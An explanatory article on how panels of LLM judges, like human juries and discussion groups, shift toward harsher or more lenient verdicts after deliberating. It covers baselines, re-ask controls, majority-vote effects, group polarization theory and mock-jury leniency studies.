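# Predicting which way panels of AI judges shift after they deliberate

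## What does it mean for a panel to shift after deliberating?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to grade, compare or classify text or conduct. Developers use LLM judges to score other models' answers, teachers use them to mark essays and exams, and online platforms use them to flag harmful posts. A panel is a group of judges, human or AI, whose separate opinions are combined into one verdict. On some panels, the members deliberate: they see one another's verdicts or reasons and may change their own before the verdict is final. The panel may then be harsher or more lenient than its members were when each judged alone. Psychologists have studied these shifts in juries and committees for decades, and they also occur in panels of AI judges. Predicting the direction of a shift requires measuring it first, and much of what looks like the effect of discussion has other causes.

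*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) divides an LLM judge into a model, a rubric and a parser. The rubric fixes the qualities to score and the range of the scale. The parser is a small program that extracts the score from the model's text and records a fixed fallback, such as 0, when the model refuses or garbles its output.

People use panels because single judges are inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of answers to thirteen models in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, but its two verdicts still disagreed 25% of the time when the answers were similar in quality.

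### Pooling and deliberating

In a panel that only pools votes, the judges never see each other's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a testing toolkit called Inspect that works this way. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading* page, a user can name several models as graders. Each one grades the answer independently, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. Inspect also stores the individual votes, so the first judgements (what each judge decides before seeing anything from the others) can be compared later.

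Pooling also has limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes' worth of information on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and on one of the tests the panel scored 72.0% while its best member scored 71.8%.

Deliberation takes several forms. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes one, used to grade a final exam that 73 undergraduates at New York University's business school took by talking to a voice agent. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each scored the transcript alone, on five dimensions worth four points each. Each model then read the other two models' scores, reasons and supporting quotations under the neutral labels "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and either revised its own scores or defended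 them. A chair, also a Claude model, then read both rounds and set the grade.

Similar systems score essays. The evaluators in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) score an essay separately and then discuss it until they reach one overall score. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026), four agents argue in turn about the essay's claim, grounds, warrant and rebuttal, and a fifth reads the whole transcript and gives the score.

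Panels in safety review usually deliberate by debating. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes content moderation in which one agent prosecutes a post, another defends it, and a third decides. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares a structured multi-agent judge with judges that score a model's response in a single pass.

Measuring a shift requires first judgements, which the New York exam and the roundtable produce routinely but the chain and the courtroom do not. In the courtroom, a prosecutor agent argues for removal because it is instructed to, so its opening statement doesn't show how it would have judged the post alone. For a chain or courtroom panel, researchers have to collect solo verdicts separately.

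Whether deliberating improves on pooling is a separate question, and the evidence so far is unfavorable to debate. Feng and colleagues found that pooling three different models reduced inconsistency by 2% to 15% relative to the best member. A debate among copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, raised its inconsistency on easy pairs from 0.129 to 0.334. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate hurt on easy pairs but helped on hard ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, though, because the pooled panels mixed different models and the debates did not.

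### The shift and its baseline

The deliberation shift, D, is the panel's verdict after discussion minus a summary of its members' first judgements:

D = G − S

Here G is the group's verdict and S is the summary, usually a mean, a median or a majority. A positive D means the panel became harsher, which can mean a higher severity rating, a heavier punishment, or more verdicts of "guilty" or "unsafe". On scales where higher numbers are better, such as exam marks, the sign must be reversed, so a panel that lowers a student's mark by one point has a shift of +1.

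The direction of a panel's shift can depend on the choice of the summary statistic S. Suppose five judges rate the severity of a post from 0 to 10, and their first ratings are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9. They discuss it and settle on 4, which is below the mean of their first ratings (4.6) but above the median (3).

| Baseline | First judgements | Shift when the panel settles on 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | +1, harsher |
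| Mean | 4.6 | −0.6, more lenient |
| Majority, counting 5 or more as "unsafe" | "safe", by 3 to 2 | none |

All three rows are correct. The median is the middle judge's rating, and that judge did end up with a harsher verdict. The mean also reflects how extreme the judge at 9 was, and the panel did move back from that extreme. The majority depends only on which side of the line the verdict falls. Lopsided ratings like these make the baselines differ, so even a plain compromise counts as a shift from one of them. If all five judges settled on 4.6, the shift would be zero against the mean and +1.6 against the median.

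A single malfunctioning judge can also distort the mean. If the judge who gave 9 had produced garbled text and the parser had recorded 0, the first judgements would be 0, 2, 3, 3 and 6. The median would still be 3, but the mean would drop to 2.8, and the same group verdict of 4 would count as a shift of +1.2 toward harshness instead of −0.6 toward leniency. Acharya and colleagues found parser failures in 0.6% of judgements on one set of test items and 3.4% on another, and the smallest judge failed on a third of the items in the harder set. They recommend replacing the mean with the geometric median, which for a single score is the ordinary median.

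Older research on human groups often uses the mean as the baseline. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, define a choice shift as any difference between the members' mean attitude before and after they interact. They distinguish this from group polarization, a shift further toward the side the group already favoured. Neither baseline suits every purpose, but an investigator who picks one after seeing the results can usually find the direction they hoped for.

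### Convergence, averages and voting rules

People use the word "drift" for several changes that need separate names. Most often, they confuse panel members moving closer together with the panel as a whole shifting in one direction.

The New York exam is a clear example of convergence. In the autumn 2025 group of 36 students, Gemini's first scores averaged 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5's 13.7 and Claude's 13.0. After the models read each other's grading, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, while Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5's by 0.3. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 3.3 points to 1.1, and the share of rubric scores on which all three agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74%. Yet the average across the three models hardly changed, from 14.33 to 14.30. Some students' marks may still have shifted, because increases on some exams can offset decreases on others in a class average.

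Gemini and Claude each moved about 45% of the way toward the average of the other two models, as they would if they were splitting the difference. Gemini, the most lenient model, moved furthest, but it also started furthest from the others, so the size of its move doesn't support Ipeirotis and Rizakos's reading that it reflects real revision. The written justifications are better evidence for that reading. In one that they reproduce, a model lowers two of its scores in response to its peers' evidence and keeps two others despite their objections.

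The average can also shift without any convergence. If the five judges in the worked example each went up by one point, to 3, 4, 4, 7 and 10, they would disagree as much as before, but the mean and the median would both be one point harsher.

The voting rule can also produce an apparent shift when no judge has changed its judgment. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six models label items as safe or unsafe. Working alone, the models had an average false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items flagged as unsafe) of 36.4%. Combining those same solo votes by majority lowered the rate to 21.6%. Someone who compared the average member before a discussion with the panel's vote after it would therefore credit the discussion with about 15 percentage points of leniency that came from majority voting.

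The reason is simple probability. Take three judges who each flag a harmless item 20% of the time, independently of one another. At least two of them flag it with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the panel flags about 10%. If each judge flagged 80% of the time, the panel would flag about 90%. A majority vote pushes rates away from one half. The treatment of ties matters too. Hu and Qu's panel needed four votes out of six to flag an item, so a three-three split counted as "safe". Six judges tossing fair coins would flag only 34% of items under that rule. Shared mistakes weaken the effect: had the six models erred independently, their majority would have raised false alarms on 8.6% of harmless items, well below the 21.6% that Hu and Qu observed. The remedy is to apply one voting rule to both the first judgements and the final ones.

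### Being asked twice

A judge who deliberates answers the same question twice, and LLM judges often change their answer when asked again, even without deliberating.

Some of the shift is noise. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the model's majority verdict. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, so the figure applies to hard cases and partly reflects sensitivity to order.

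Asking judges to think again also changes their answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. They then ran three separate continuations from the same starting answers. The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when each reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 50.6% when they saw the others' reasoning as well. Without the first condition, a researcher would have attributed the whole 46.9% to peer influence.

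The continuation in which each copy reconsidered alone is a re-ask control, meaning that judges answer again without learning any other judge's verdict. An investigator records the first judgements and then continues every case in two ways. In one, the judges see their peers' material. In the other, they get the same instruction to review their answer but see nothing from anyone else. The effect of deliberation is the difference between the two final results. In the worked example, suppose the five judges gave 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9 when re-asked alone. Their median would be 4, the same as the group's verdict, so none of the +1 shift against the median would be due to discussion.

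Subtracting one path from the other also cancels the original baseline, since both paths start from the same first judgements. But someone still has to choose a rule for pooling the re-asked judges' answers, because those judges never talked to each other.

The control should match the real condition closely, because even small differences in wording can affect how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions when they told it simply to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. The rate varied even more between models. On the main set of questions, with no peers present, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. These rates come from factual questions that had already split the panel, so they probably overstate how often a judge would change its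 mind on an ordinary case, and they should not be applied to severity ratings.

Researchers have also designed controls that match more than the wording of the prompt. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes one in which agents see only their own earlier answer and the usual revision prompt. In another, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer, more cluttered prompt is enough to change answers. Hu and Qu showed their models six simulated peers who each declined to comment.

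In that last control, with six silent peers and a second request, the average model's false-alarm rate rose 20 points, from 36.4% to 56.5%, even though nobody had stated a verdict. Random flips would largely cancel out over many cases, but a consistent shift toward harsher verdicts adds up, and without the control it would be mistaken for an effect of deliberation.

### Shifts and errors

Even if a shift survives the control, whether it is a mistake depends on the right answer. If the post in the worked example deserves a 4, the panel's first judgements had a median that was too lenient and a mean that was too harsh, and discussion brought the panel to the right score. If the post deserves a 3, the median of the first judgements was right and discussion moved the panel away from it.

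On questions with known answers, peer influence can correct errors or introduce them. Hao and colleagues identified 960 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer when re-asked alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. The switch corrected an error in 349 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 316. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging full reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, so the group's accuracy was 77.35% either way.

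Grading and safety review seldom have an answer key. In the New York exam, the instructor's marks initially matched those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence behind them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call that comparison informal, and they have not yet had experts re-mark the exams without seeing the panel's scores. Without that check, the 1.3-point drop in Gemini's marks could be a correction or a loss of accuracy.

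## Do human groups move further in the direction they already lean?

Human groups usually move a modest amount further in the direction they already lean when most members start on the same side of a question that has no provable answer. This is called group polarization. It means that the deliberation shift D has the same sign as S − N, where S summarizes the first judgements and N is the neutral point of the scale, so a group whose first judgements average on the harsh side of neutral becomes harsher.

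### From risky shifts to group polarization

The finding grew out of Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner found that groups tended to choose riskier options than their members had chosen on average beforehand, and psychologists named the effect the "risky shift".

Experiments of this kind used short dilemmas. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Group Polarization* (2016), Frederica has a secure job at a bank and an offer from a startup that may well fail. Participants state the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which they would advise her to take the offer, so a lower number means accepting more risk. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) used twelve dilemmas and confirmed that groups took more risk. Members'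 private decisions after the discussion shifted just as far, and the change was still there two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion did not become more or less willing to take risks over time.

In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch used six dilemmas on which the direction of the shift depended on where people started. On three, people start out risky and become riskier, and on the other three they start out cautious and become more cautious. Bem and colleagues suggested that people take more risk when they share responsibility for a decision, or that bold people have more influence in groups. Either explanation would make groups riskier on every dilemma, so neither accounts for the shifts toward caution.

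Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the pattern was not specific to risk. They asked small groups of French secondary-school students to discuss statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, and to agree on a position on a seven-point scale. The students were initially mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed this study and nine others in *Group-Induced Extremization*. In two of the others, Myers and Bishop (1970) formed groups of more and less racially prejudiced students to discuss race relations, and Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) studied risky and cautious choices again, using a scale with a clear midpoint.

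| Study and topic | Scale | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| Myers and Bishop, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 |
| Myers and Bishop, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, risky dilemmas | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 |
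| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, cautious dilemmas | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 |

Every mean moved away from its neutral point, though some only slightly. Lamm and colleagues count Fraser, Gouge and Billig's result as polarization only on the risky dilemmas. Several of the studies also had a re-ask control, in which answers did not become more extreme.

### Myers and Kaplan's mock juries

Myers and Kaplan (1976) tested this with judgements of guilt. They wrote traffic cases in two versions, with strong or weak evidence against the defendant, and gave them to groups of students acting as juries. The students rated the defendant's guilt individually before and after discussing the case, and recommended a punishment.

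After discussion, the students were more convinced of the defendant's guilt and recommended harsher punishment in the strong cases, but were more convinced of innocence and recommended milder punishment in the weak ones. D therefore had opposite signs for the two sets of cases on both measures. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups polarized less when members only stated their opinions without discussing them.

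Myers and Kaplan created the lean themselves by changing the evidence. This is an advantage over the study of prejudice, in which Myers and Bishop grouped people by the views they already held, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But stronger evidence also gives jurors more arguments for conviction, so we can't tell whether the students responded to their group's lean or to the extra arguments. The students also rated guilt on a scale, in minor cases where nobody's liberty was at stake. A criminal jury has to reach a verdict, and in that setting a faction for acquittal tends to have more influence than an equally large faction for conviction. Juries that set punitive damages in dollars follow a different pattern.

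### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. One is persuasive-arguments theory, which Burnstein and Vinokur developed. According to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), the theory holds that people form a first opinion from a sample of the arguments on a question. If most of the available arguments favour one side, most members will lean that way, though each will know a somewhat different set of arguments. When they talk, each hears new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already preferred, so the members move further toward it.

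Social-comparison theory explains the shift by what members learn about each other. People tend to value one end of a scale, such as boldness in business or caution with someone else's health, and like to think they are further toward that end than most of their peers. When they find that others in the group are just as bold or cautious, they move further toward that end to get ahead again. A related idea, social identity, is that members adopt a more extreme version of their group's position to distinguish the group from its rivals.

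For a group that leans one way, persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory normally predict the same direction of shift, because the values that make a position admirable also shape people's first judgements and the arguments they know. The theories differ on what the discussion must provide. If persuasive arguments drive the shift, members must hear reasons that are new to them, and they could shift without learning anyone else's position. If social comparison drives it, learning the others' positions should be enough.

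### Six judges pooling their arguments

Suppose six judges are rating how harmful an abusive post is. Each judge knows three arguments, each either harsh (such as "the author named the victim") or lenient (such as "the author was quoting a song"). A judge's rating is the number of harsh arguments they know minus the number of lenient ones, with zero as neutral. In discussion, the judges share all their arguments, and everyone accepts them.

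There are six harsh arguments, H1 to H6, and three lenient ones, L1 to L3:

- Judge 1 knows H1, H2 and L1.
- Judge 2 knows H2, H3 and L1.
- Judge 3 knows H3, H4 and L2.
- Judge 4 knows H4, H5 and L2.
- Judge 5 knows H5, H6 and L3.
- Judge 6 knows H6, H1 and L3.

Each judge starts at 2 − 1 = +1. After the discussion, they all know six harsh arguments and three lenient ones, so they all finish at 6 − 3 = +3. The panel has become two points harsher even though its members agreed exactly at the start.

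The same first ratings can lead to quite different results if the judges hold different arguments:

| What the judges know | First rating of each | Known to all after discussion | Final rating | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harsh and lenient arguments, as above | +1 | 6 harsh, 3 lenient | +3 | +2 |
| The same two harsh arguments and the same lenient one | +1 | 2 harsh, 1 lenient | +1 | 0 |
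| The same two harsh arguments, and a different lenient one each | +1 | 2 harsh, 6 lenient | −4 | −5 |

In the second row, nobody has anything new to say. In the third, all the judges know the arguments for harshness but different judges know different arguments for leniency, and discussion reverses the panel's lean. On this account, the direction of a shift depends on the arguments that members don't yet share. The initial lean predicts it well only when those arguments favor the same side as the shared ones. They probably usually do, since both come from the same pool, but nobody can check this from the first ratings alone.

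The example also assumes that arguments add up, so six reasons against three weigh more than two against one. That makes sense if each argument is a separate piece of evidence. If the judges went by proportions instead, the panel in the first row wouldn't shift, because two thirds of the arguments are harsh both before and after the discussion.

### Testing the explanations

Myers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of hearing other people's arguments from the effect of learning their positions. They ran three conditions, each with 46 students in ten groups. In the first, students took turns stating their answers to the dilemmas without discussing them. In the second, they discussed each dilemma for up to three minutes without revealing their answers. In the third, they did both. The table gives the mean answers in tenths, so 3.31 is a chance of about 3.3 in 10. The combined shift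 is the move toward risk on the risky dilemmas plus the move toward caution on the cautious ones. Myers and colleagues calculated it before rounding.

| Condition | Risky dilemmas | Cautious dilemmas | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 3.46 → 3.29 | 7.08 → 7.24 | 0.33 |
| Arguments only | 3.31 → 2.71 | 7.10 → 7.47 | 0.96 |
| Both | 3.41 → 3.06 | 7.49 → 7.68 | 0.53 |

The combined shift was statistically significant in every condition, so stating positions was enough to produce some polarization. Arguments alone produced the most, which fits persuasive-arguments theory, but the differences between conditions were not significant. Oddly, arguments and positions together moved people less than arguments alone.

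Students did misjudge their peers in the way social-comparison theory requires. On the risky dilemmas, they thought other students would demand a chance of success about 10 percentage points higher than they demanded themselves. But the students who thought they were riskiest relative to their peers did not shift more once Myers and colleagues controlled for how risky each student's initial answers were. Students who had only discussed arguments could also guess each other's answers slightly better than chance, so the conditions did not completely separate arguments from information about positions.

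Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis pooled later experiments on the two theories. The average correlation with the size of the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that both processes operate and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The difference is hard to apply to ordinary discussions because experimenters decide how many new arguments to supply and how much to reveal about other people's positions, and a stronger manipulation gives a larger correlation.

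Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur replied that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) added a cause that neither side had considered. Their two studies support the idea that people become more extreme partly because they repeat their own view during a discussion.

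These mechanisms may not be needed to explain some of the published shifts. Lamm and colleagues pointed out that in many of the experiments most members were on one side and a few on the other, and that a minority giving way to the majority is enough to make the average more extreme. In their example, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. The dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes. The mean rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so the group has polarized by the usual measure, even though the only person who moved became less extreme. The median stays at 1.5, so measuring from the median would show no shift. Lamm and colleagues did not think this explained everything, because one study had found that individuals' positions also became more extreme.

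### Where the rule fails

The two theories make opposite predictions for an evenly split group, which has no lean to extend. If members compare themselves mainly with their own side, the two camps should move further apart. If members respond mainly to arguments, the camps should move closer together, because each hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments that tested these predictions with 455 undergraduates, in groups with two camps of similar size. The camps moved much closer together. The group averages still polarized, but this shift was much smaller than the narrowing of the gap between the camps. The camps moved least on popular topics, as they would if members had already heard most of the arguments.

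The rule also applies only to matters of judgement. Psychologists distinguish these from problems with a demonstrably correct answer, which *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* calls intellective problems. If five members of a group have made the same arithmetical mistake and the sixth can show it to them, the group should move toward the sixth member's answer, against its initial lean.

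How people conduct the discussion also matters. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado at which liberals moved to the left on three political issues after talking among themselves, while conservatives moved to the right. It also cites more recent work in which like-minded groups became less extreme when their discussion had suitable structure. Fulay and Roy tested one form of structure, a tool that uses a language model to voice the objections of people who are absent. The 19 students who tried it at an assembly on campus sustainability reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the study had no comparison group and the students had spent part of the day in other discussions.

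The most direct challenge comes from groups that meet every condition for polarization and still don't polarize. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) recruited American football fans to bet up to $7 of charity money against a point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. A bet on the favourite pays off only if the team wins by more than the spread. Gabbay and colleagues formed groups of three who had picked the same team but wanted to bet different amounts, and had them chat online for 20 to 30 minutes before each placed a final bet.

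Bets should have grown under either theory, whether the group picked the favourite or the underdog. In the 160 groups whose members settled on the same amount, bets on favourites rose by an average of $1.44. Bets on underdogs rose by $0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

Gabbay and colleagues think the fans were discussing an easier question than the one they were betting on. It is much easier to argue about whether a team will win than about whether it will win by more than eight points. Fans who bet on the favourite to beat the spread all expect it to win the game. Fans who bet on the underdog may disagree about who will win, because an underdog can lose narrowly and still pay off. A group of fans who all bet on the underdog could therefore include people on both sides of neutral on the question they were discussing.

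This accounts for the flat underdog bets, but explaining the rise in bets on favourites takes a further step. Someone who bets $4 on the favourite and someone who bets $7 are both confident that it will win, so they sound much alike, while someone who bets nothing sounds doubtful. The two confident fans agree on a bet, perhaps $5.50, and the doubter joins them. The mean of their first bets was $3.67, so the group has moved up by $1.83. If this is right, groups that start further apart should shift more, and they did. Bets on favourites rose by $1.82 when the first bets were $7 apart and by $0.92 when they were closer. They also rose more when all three people could talk to each other ($2.10) than when the person with the middle bet had to relay everything ($1.07). The older theories do little to explain either difference. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out that they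 predict polarization for any like-minded group on a matter of judgement, however its first opinions are spread.

This is one experiment on one kind of bet, and what the fans were really discussing is inferred from their bets. But anyone who forecasts a shift from a group's lean faces the same problem. Moderators may all rate a post as moderately harmful and still disagree about whether it is a threat. If they spend the discussion on that question, their shared lean toward "harmful" may be a poor guide to where they end up.

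## When does deliberation make verdicts of guilt more lenient?

Deliberation makes conviction less likely mainly in close cases, where jurors start out almost evenly divided and the law requires them to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. When a large majority favours conviction from the start, deliberation usually makes conviction more likely. Mock-jury experiments support the finding about close cases fairly well, but researchers disagree about how far it holds for real juries.

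### The first vote

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. They compared deliberation to developing a photograph, because it reveals an outcome that is "pre-determined." Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies in *Jury Decision Making* and called the first-ballot majority's success one of the most robust findings in jury research.

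The 90% figure may overstate how well jurors' private first judgements predict the verdict, because jurors may influence each other before or during the first ballot. According to Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, juries typically take this ballot 20 to 45 minutes into their deliberations, before they have discussed the trial in any depth. Some juries vote by raising their hands or announcing their choices one at a time, so a juror who votes late may already be going along with the others.

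Kalven and Zeisel's better-known finding is that juries are more lenient than judges. They asked the judges in about 3,500 trials what verdict they would have given. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% of the trials and harsher in 3%. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* reports a similar imbalance in more than 300 later trials. These results don't show that deliberation made the jurors more lenient, because they may have been more lenient than the judge before they deliberated.

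The majority on a jury's first ballot tends to win whether it favors conviction or acquittal, so we can't work out the direction of the shift from that alone. We also need to know how often juries start from each possible split and what verdicts they reach from there.

### From a split to a verdict

The psychologist James Davis introduced a way of doing this in 1973. A social decision scheme is a table that gives the probability of each group verdict for each possible split of first votes. The probability that a jury convicts is then

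P(convict) = Σ P(split) × P(convict given that split)

where the sum runs over all the splits. If a share p of the population would vote to convict, and jurors are a random sample of it, the chance that exactly k out of n jurors start on the guilty side is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The other factor is the decision scheme, which researchers either estimate from the behaviour of real groups or invent to test a theory. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, stress that a scheme summarizes everything that happens between the first votes and the verdict, including persuasion, social pressure and compromise. The scheme can differ from the official voting rule. A jury that must be unanimous can still follow a majority scheme if the minority usually gives in.

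Suppose that in juries of six, a side with four or more jurors always wins, and a three-three tie ends in acquittal 80% of the time. The table shows how often each split occurs when half of all jurors would convict, and when 70% would.

| First votes (guilty–not guilty) | Frequency if p = 0.5 | Frequency if p = 0.7 | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 0.016 | 0.118 | 1 |
| 5–1 | 0.094 | 0.303 | 1 |
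| 4–2 | 0.234 | 0.324 | 1 |
| 3–3 | 0.313 | 0.185 | 0.2 |
| 2–4 | 0.234 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 1–5 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0–6 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0 |

When p is 0.5, the jury convicts with probability 0.344 + 0.2 × 0.313, or about 41%. When p is 0.7, the probability is 0.744 + 0.2 × 0.185, or about 78%. So the same scheme makes juries 9 points more lenient than individual jurors in one case and 8 points harsher in the other. Juries and jurors convict equally often when p is about 0.6:

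| Jurors who would convict | Juries that convict | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | −19 |
| 50% | 41% | −9 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 78% | +8 |
| 90% | 99% | +9 |

Majority rule pushes conviction rates away from one half, which can look like group polarization even if nobody hears a new argument. The tie rule always lowers conviction rates. When p is 0.7, juries would convict 84% of defendants if tied juries convicted half the time, so majority rule adds 14 points and the tie rule subtracts 6. An investigator who used the majority of first votes as the baseline and split ties evenly would therefore find a lenient shift in both cases.

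The harsher result at 70% also depends on juries that start with four votes for guilt always convicting. About a third of juries start with that split. If fewer than about three quarters of them convicted, and the rest acquitted or failed to agree, juries would be more lenient than individual jurors even at 70%.

Real groups follow different schemes for different tasks. Under a proportional scheme, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the group, so juries convict as often as individual jurors would. Kerr and colleagues know of no group that works this way. Majority schemes fit the widest range of tasks, especially matters of judgement. When a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, the scheme favours that answer, so a faction that holds it is more likely to win than an equally large faction that doesn't.

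The leniency asymmetry is the claim that a faction for acquittal has more influence than an equally large faction for conviction, as if acquittal were partly a "correct" answer. Without it, we might expect a symmetric majority scheme, in which the larger faction tends to prevail whichever verdict it favours, because guilt is usually a matter of judgement.

### A car theft with a close verdict

*Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (MacCoun, 1984) shows the asymmetry in an experiment. MacCoun adjusted the evidence in a fictional car-theft trial until the case was close. Students followed the transcript while listening to an audio re-enactment, gave private verdicts, and then deliberated in small groups.

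Working alone, 52.6% of the students voted to convict. Of the 87 groups, 29.9% convicted, 47.1% acquitted and 23.0% could not agree. How much of the drop in convictions counts as leniency depends on how we treat the hung juries, but even among groups that reached a verdict, only 39% convicted.

The students' own views shifted too. Their average guilt rating fell from 12.23 before deliberation to 10.66 after, on a scale with a midpoint of 11.5. Because they started slightly on the guilty side, group polarization would have moved them further toward guilt. MacCoun suggested that the point at which a mock jury is balanced lies above the middle of the scale. The break-even point of 60% in the example with six jurors is also above the middle.

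Fifty-nine of the groups had four members, and for these MacCoun tabulated the verdicts by first votes:

| First votes (guilty–not guilty) | Groups | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 2–2 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0–4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A majority of three jurors out of four got its verdict in 8 of 12 groups when it favored acquittal, but in only 10 of 26 when it favored conviction. Most of this difference comes from hung juries, because a lone juror who held out for acquittal often blocked a conviction but seldom won over the other three. Excluding hung juries, the majority got its verdict 80% of the time when it favored acquittal and 71% of the time when it favored conviction. Tied groups acquitted seven times and convicted three times, a difference that could easily be chance.

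### Reasonable doubt as the explanation

The usual explanation for the shift toward leniency is the standard of proof. In a criminal trial, the jury must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who favours acquittal therefore only has to raise one doubt that the others can't dismiss, while a juror who favours conviction has to answer every doubt. That makes the argument for acquittal easier to win, even when the jury is evenly split.

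Civil trials use a lower standard, the preponderance of the evidence, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Both sides then have roughly the same task, so the asymmetry should disappear. By the same logic, a standard that required judges to act on any suspicion would favour the harsher side. This possibility matters for AI safety graders.

MacCoun tested this by giving some students the criminal standard and others the civil one. The instructions affected the students' judgements before they deliberated, when the individual conviction rate was 14.9 percentage points lower under reasonable doubt. But the explanation also requires tied groups to behave differently under the two standards.

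Tied groups that reached a verdict acquitted more often under reasonable doubt (five of six) than under the civil standard (two of four). This difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. Contrary to the prediction, three-to-one majorities for conviction won slightly more often under reasonable doubt (3 of 7 groups) than under the civil standard (7 of 19). MacCoun concluded that the data did not support the explanation.

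This was a poor test, as MacCoun acknowledged. The comparison of tied groups rested on only ten verdicts. About 31% of the four-person groups hung, compared with roughly 5% of real juries in Kalven and Zeisel's survey, and some of these groups had given up long before their time ran out. MacCoun proposed a better experiment that would use the private first votes to form juries that all began evenly split.

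### Juries built to be tied

MacCoun and Kerr (1988) ran experiments of this kind in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*. Their meta-analysis of earlier mock-jury research found the asymmetry to be reliable across a variety of experimental settings. They then tested two possible reasons for it.

One possible explanation for the asymmetry toward leniency was that college students are unusually lenient. In the first experiment, groups of students and groups of people from the wider community began deliberating with their members split two to two. The asymmetry was equally large in both, so youth or education doesn't seem to explain it.

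The other explanation was the standard of proof. In the second experiment, participants received either the reasonable-doubt or the preponderance instruction, and some deliberated in groups that began split two to two. As this explanation predicts, these groups favoured acquittal under reasonable doubt but favoured neither verdict under the preponderance standard.

The remaining participants in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* privately wrote down arguments for each verdict instead of deliberating, which makes them a useful version of the re-ask control. Group members' preferences became more lenient, but theirs did not. So the shift depended on something in the exchange with other people, not just on thinking about the case for longer or considering both sides.

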